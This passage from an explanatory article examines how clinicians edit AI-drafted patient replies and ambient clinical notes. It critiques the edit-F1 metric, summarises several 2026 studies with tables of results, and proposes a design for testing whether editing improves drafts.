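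Edit-F1 only predicts edits, because the clinician writes a reply independently and nobody edits the draft. When clinicians do edit drafts, they often keep wording they wouldn't have chosen themselves, so they probably make fewer changes than the score predicts. The advantage of an independent reply is that the draft can't influence it, whereas real edits are subject to automation bias, as the eye surgeons' were.

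The judge agreed with human labels on 96% of 50 test sentences, which is less impressive than it sounds because a weaker model that answered "no match" to almost everything agreed on 74%.

### How models and clinicians scored

The main comparison used 100 realistic but partly synthetic patient messages, each with a real, de-identified record summary. A primary care doctor wrote the replies. Some models also got a prompt listing eight themes that appear in good replies, such as empathy, questions about symptoms and contingency plans.

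| Source of the draft | Precision | Recall | Edit-F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS, plain prompt | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, plain prompt | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, prompt with themes | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, plain prompt | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompt with themes | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| Another clinician's reply | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

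For the last row, a doctor and two nurses each replied to 40 of the messages, and the researchers treated each person's reply as a draft for the other two. A colleague's reply scored 0.24, so the best model, at 0.26, did about as well as a human draft on this measure. A draft can score above 0.24 because a longer one can cover points that several clinicians would make. That is probably why Gemini has higher recall and lower precision than a colleague.

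Scores were lower on 300 real messages, where the models' answers were compared with the replies clinicians had sent. The researchers tested only small models on these messages, to keep the data on a secure server, and the best scored 0.15. Some of the clinicians' replies included standard paragraphs or depended on facts missing from the record summary.

A second model labeled the theme of each sentence, and the table shows how often each theme appeared. The unadapted models are three small models given a plain prompt, and their results are averaged over three sets of messages.

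| Share of replies with | Clinicians, all three sets | Clinicians, real sent replies only | Unadapted models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A medical assessment | 34% | 38% | 89% |
| Treatment advice | 19% | 27% | 82% |
| A question about symptoms | 36% | 5% | 2% |
| A question about medicines | 30% | 2% | 5% |
| A contingency plan | 22% | 3% | 18% |

The models gave assessments and plans far more often than clinicians in every set, so that finding is solid. The finding that the models ask too few questions is weaker. In two of the sets, clinicians replied through a form with a separate box for each theme and were asked what they would include with unlimited time, which probably prompted questions they wouldn't otherwise have asked. In the replies they had actually sent, clinicians asked about symptoms only 5% of the time.

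Treating real replies as the standard is also risky, because only 3% of them included a contingency plan. When Seegmiller and colleagues trained the small models on 144,000 sent replies, the share of drafts with a contingency plan fell from 18% to 2%. Those models had the best edit-F1 on the real messages, although only by 0.01. A developer who chose models by this score would have picked models whose drafts seldom tell patients when to call.

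A further round of training partly fixed this. The researchers made versions of replies with a theme added or removed and trained the models to prefer the versions that included it. The share of drafts with contingency plans rose to 25%, but edit-F1 on the real messages fell slightly to 0.14.

### Why a good draft can score low

In one published example, a patient with seasonal allergies asked whether to try something stronger or come in. One clinician expressed sympathy and asked which medicines the patient had tried and what had helped. Another asked six questions and told the patient to call for an appointment, and to call the triage nurses if the symptoms got worse. By a hand count, the first reply has two sentences and the second has eight, and one sentence matches. Either reply would score 0.20 as a draft for the other.

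The shorter reply would get 0 for directness because it only asks questions. But a draft that said "Yes, come in this week" would lose edit-F1 points when compared with that reply, because the metric treats the sentence as one the clinician would have to delete. Edit-F1 measures how far a draft is from one person's reply, which may be vague or incomplete.

Clinicians differed most on the themes that matter for actionability. When the researchers checked whether two clinicians' replies contained the same themes, agreement was 0.80 for empathy and for questions about symptoms, but 0.07 for treatment planning and 0.06 for contingency plans. Some clinicians said that a contingency plan burdens the patient more than it helps. A draft with a good plan would therefore score well with one clinician and badly with another.

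The 0.06 agreement on whether to include a contingency plan is uncertain because it comes from 40 messages and three people. The paper's appendix also gives two conflicting values, 0.24 and 0.64, for how much of one clinician's contingency text another's reply covers, and 0.64 would be hard to reconcile with such low agreement. Even so, the published replies clearly differ in how much each clinician asks and warns.

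In Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), Timothy Burdick, a co-author of the edit-F1 paper, guesses that a draft helps physicians substantially only if they edit less than 30% of it. Measured by edit-F1, even a colleague's reply would miss that threshold by a wide margin. Yet the physicians he works with report that drafts save about 25% of their time on shorter messages, which suggests that they accept a good deal of text they wouldn't have written.

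Edit-F1 is still useful for comparing two tools that draft replies for the same clinicians, because each clinician's habits affect both scores. It roughly indicates which tool's drafts would need less rewriting, but not whether a patient would get a better answer.

### Edits to clinical notes run the other way

Clinicians edit different kinds of drafts in different ways, which suggests that their edits don't measure quality in general. In replies to patients, the eye surgeons cut vague caution and added practical advice. Ambient documentation tools record a visit and draft a note for the patient's record, which the clinician corrects and signs. In these notes, clinicians often add qualifications and replace everyday words with medical ones.

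*Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared 62,811 sections of notes before and after clinicians edited them at the University of California, Irvine. The researchers searched the reworded passages for 536 hedging terms and found 6,990 hedges in the originals and 10,381 in the replacements, a rise of 49%. Where the changes had a clear direction, 3,440 sections became less certain and 2,516 became more certain.

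Hedges rose mostly because the text got longer. The reworded passages grew 43%, from an average of 3.8 words per section to 5.45, while the rate of hedging barely changed, from about 2.9 hedges per 100 words before editing to 3.0 after. Zhou and colleagues also didn't count the hedges in the 216,199 sentences that clinicians deleted, so the finished notes may contain fewer hedges than the drafts.

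The list of hedges is also broad, including "or", "if" and "consider". The "if" in "Call if the pain gets worse" would count as a hedge, though it introduces a condition that makes the advice easier to follow. Replacing "or" with "if" was the second most common swap. The most common was replacing "likely" with "possibly" (71 times), which does express less certainty.

Individual examples are better evidence that clinicians add warranted caution. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, classified 713 edits in 200 notes. Clinicians changed "due to" to "likely due to", and "no retinal or optic nerve disease" to "no obvious retinal or optic nerve disease". After a negative blood test, one clinician replaced a firm diagnosis of dermatomyositis (an inflammatory muscle and skin disease) with a suspected drug reaction. But only 4.1%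 of the edits changed the level of certainty, while 7.2% switched between everyday and medical wording and 40% involved tests, procedures or orders.

Clinicians also show a small preference for professional wording. Cho, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation*, examined 71,173 note sections for cases where an everyday term disappeared and its medical equivalent appeared, such as "high blood pressure" becoming "hypertension". They found 7,576 cases, about 1% of the everyday terms that clinicians deleted. Clinicians mostly shortened the notes, and the deletions weren't aimed at plain language, since everyday terms fell by 28% and medical terms by 29%.

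Scoring patient replies by the standards clinicians apply when editing notes would reward "hypertension" over "high blood pressure". Clinicians most likely edit notes and patient messages differently because notes have a different reader and purpose. This is an inference, because none of the studies had the same clinicians edit both a note and a patient message about the same visit.

Interviews give some evidence that clinicians edit for reasons other than making text clear to patients. In *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), 25 of 30 clinicians mentioned billing, legal or evidence requirements as reasons for their edits. One had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus" for legal protection in case the diagnosis changed. Another said that notes are mainly for clinicians, even though patients can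 read them. One participant wanted patients' take-home summaries to be easier to understand and act on, the opposite of the usual change to a note.

Part of the difference may instead come from the drafts. Several clinicians in the same interviews said that the tool turned a possibility they had mentioned into a definite diagnosis. Putting "likely" back restores warranted uncertainty, and the four hedging tests would also credit that edit in a patient reply. If drafts of notes are too certain and drafts of replies are too cautious, clinicians could apply the same standard to both and still edit them in opposite directions.

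The amount of editing in notes also depends on the clinician. Cho and colleagues sorted 207 clinicians by how they edited. Most (175) made moderate changes, 28 removed about eight times as many everyday terms per section as the moderate group, and 4 made almost no changes. Specialty didn't significantly explain the differences. A clinic that scored its tool by the number of edits could therefore get a better score by giving the tool to different clinicians.

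### Which edits are worth learning from

Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, propose a way to separate useful edits from the rest. Some of the researchers work at Abridge, a company that makes an ambient documentation tool. They first split each revision into atomic edits, the smallest changes that each have a single reason, and then sort every edit in three ways:

- Clinical edits change medical content, while non-clinical edits change only formatting or style. Clinical edits include correcting an error, adding something missing, cutting unneeded detail, making a term more specific and changing the level of certainty.
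- Grounded edits have support in the information the model received. Ungrounded edits rest on something it never saw, such as a conversation in the corridor.
- Global edits would suit most clinicians, while personal edits reflect one clinician's or one group's preferences.

An ungrounded edit, one that adds information the model wasn't given, can be correct without being a sign that the model wrote badly. Training on such edits can also teach a model to make things up. If a surgeon adds "Your eye pressure was normal on Tuesday" from memory, a model trained on that reply may start to report normal pressures that appear nowhere in its input.

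Jeong and colleagues estimate that more than 45% of edited notes in a set of 30,000 visits contained at least one ungrounded edit. A language model flagged 57% of the notes, and one of the researchers read 20 of them and agreed with 80% of the flags, which gives 45.6%. Allowing only for the small sample of 20, the figure could plausibly be from about 32% to 54%. Any ungrounded edits the model missed would raise it.

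Here is how the categories might apply to edits of a reply about swimming.

| Edit | Category | Does it count against the draft? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deletes "I am an AI and cannot give medical advice" | Non-clinical, probably global | Yes |
| Changes "one month" to "two weeks", as in the discharge sheet the model had | Clinical, grounded | Yes |
| Makes the same change from the surgeon's own rule, which isn't in the record | Clinical, ungrounded | No, but it shows that the tool needs the rule |
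| Changes "Hello" to "Hi there" | Non-clinical, personal | No |
| Adds "Call the same day if the eye hurts" | Clinical, ungrounded if read strictly | Yes |

The last row shows a problem with applying this scheme for notes to replies. The scheme counts added content as grounded if it appears in the material the model received, which makes sense for a summary of a patient's record. But contingency plans usually come from general medical knowledge, so a strict filter would discard some of the edits that most improve actionability. An evaluator of patient replies should also accept clinical guidelines as support.

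The researchers then tested whether models learn better from selected edits. They had no public set of real edits, so they used 5,821 hospital stays from MIMIC-III, a public database of hospital records. Three small models each drafted summaries of the stays. In place of a clinician, GPT-5.5 edited each draft to match the content and style of the summary a clinician had written. The next table shows the results of training each model on all the edits.

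| Model | Overlap with medical terms in the clinician's summary | Accuracy against the patient's notes (1 to 5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.229 to 0.359 | 2.32 to 2.14 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.253 to 0.380 | 3.39 to 1.94 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.290 to 0.363 | 2.92 to 1.95 |

Every model's output became more similar to the clinicians' text but less faithful to the record. An evaluator who checked only similarity would have called this an improvement. Edit-F1 has the same weakness because it also rewards similarity.

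Undoing the ungrounded edits before training kept much of the gain in similarity with little or no loss of accuracy. Nurse practitioners compared the models' summaries for ten hospital stays. In eight, they judged the original model's summary better supported than the summary from the model trained on all the edits. In nine, they judged the summary from the model trained only on grounded edits at least as well supported as the original model's.

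Removing personal edits as well didn't clearly help. The new summary then matched or beat the original in only six of the ten stays, though ten is too few to show a real difference. The model that sorted the edits also labeled them poorly, agreeing with experts on global versus personal in 13 of 25 cases, about the rate expected by chance. The experts were unanimous on 16 of the 25. Filtering out edits that rest on unseen facts is therefore reasonable, but a clinic can't yet rely on a model to recognize personal taste.

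### A test of drafts against sent replies

A clinic that wants to know whether editing improves its drafts has to rate both the draft and the edited version. The following design also shows which edits reflect faults in the draft.

1. Sample drafts at random from all those the tool produced, including drafts that clinicians sent unchanged or ignored. Looking only at edited drafts leaves out the faults that clinicians missed. An ignored draft isn't necessarily a bad one either. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*, the tool also wrote drafts for messages that got no reply at all, which were 80% of the total.
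2. Have two clinicians edit each draft separately, with the same record in front of them. A change that both make is probably a response to a fault. A change that only one makes may be a preference or something the other overlooked, and the raters' scores can help to tell which.
3. Have a third clinician reply to some of the messages without seeing the draft. The clinic can then check whether edit-F1 predicts how much the two editors change.
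4. Ask the editors to record a reason for each change as they make it. The options could be a wrong fact, a hard word, no clear answer, padding, a missing step, information the tool didn't have, and personal preference. The researchers who coded the 200 notes could not tell from the text alone why clinicians had made a change.
5. Remove names and signatures, then have other raters score the drafts and the edited replies with the same rubric and checklist, following the 100-question design.
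6. Report the change in each quality separately, with the word count beside it. Also report the faults that raters found in drafts neither editor changed.

Suppose editing raises scores by an average of 0.3 points on a five-point scale, and the change varies between drafts with a standard deviation of 1. The clinic would then need about 90 edited drafts for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If clinicians edit only 30% of drafts, it would have to sample about 300.

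### How shorter text can pass for better text

Clinicians delete a lot, and several common measures improve when text gets shorter, regardless of which sentences are deleted. A useful control is a third version of each draft, cut to the length of the sent reply by deleting sentences at random. The numbers below, invented to illustrate the comparison, show the share of 100 replies that pass each of five checks.

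| Check | Draft | Draft cut at random | Sent reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 60 words | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| Sixth-grade level or below | 30% | 30% | 55% |
| No needless disclaimer or referral | 45% | 65% | 90% |
| Answer in the first sentence | 50% | 50% | 65% |
| Every symptom that needs a call | 70% | 45% | 45% |
| Average | 43% | 54% | 67% |

The average score rises by 24 points from the draft to the sent reply, but deleting text from the draft at random raises it by 11 points. If the clinic leaves word count out of the total, random cuts no longer help, and the averages are 49% for drafts, 48% for randomly cut drafts and 64% for sent replies. The 15-point rise from draft to sent reply then comes from clinicians' choices about what to remove and reword.

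Even this fairer average does not show the most serious change. In this example, 25 more patients in every 100 receive a reply that leaves out a symptom they should call about, and clinicians kept the warnings no more often than random deletion did. The editors may have judged that those patients already knew what to watch for. If so, their recorded reasons would show it. If they cut the warnings only to save space, a tool trained on the sent replies would learn to leave them out of the draft, and the next clinician would have to notice that they were missing.
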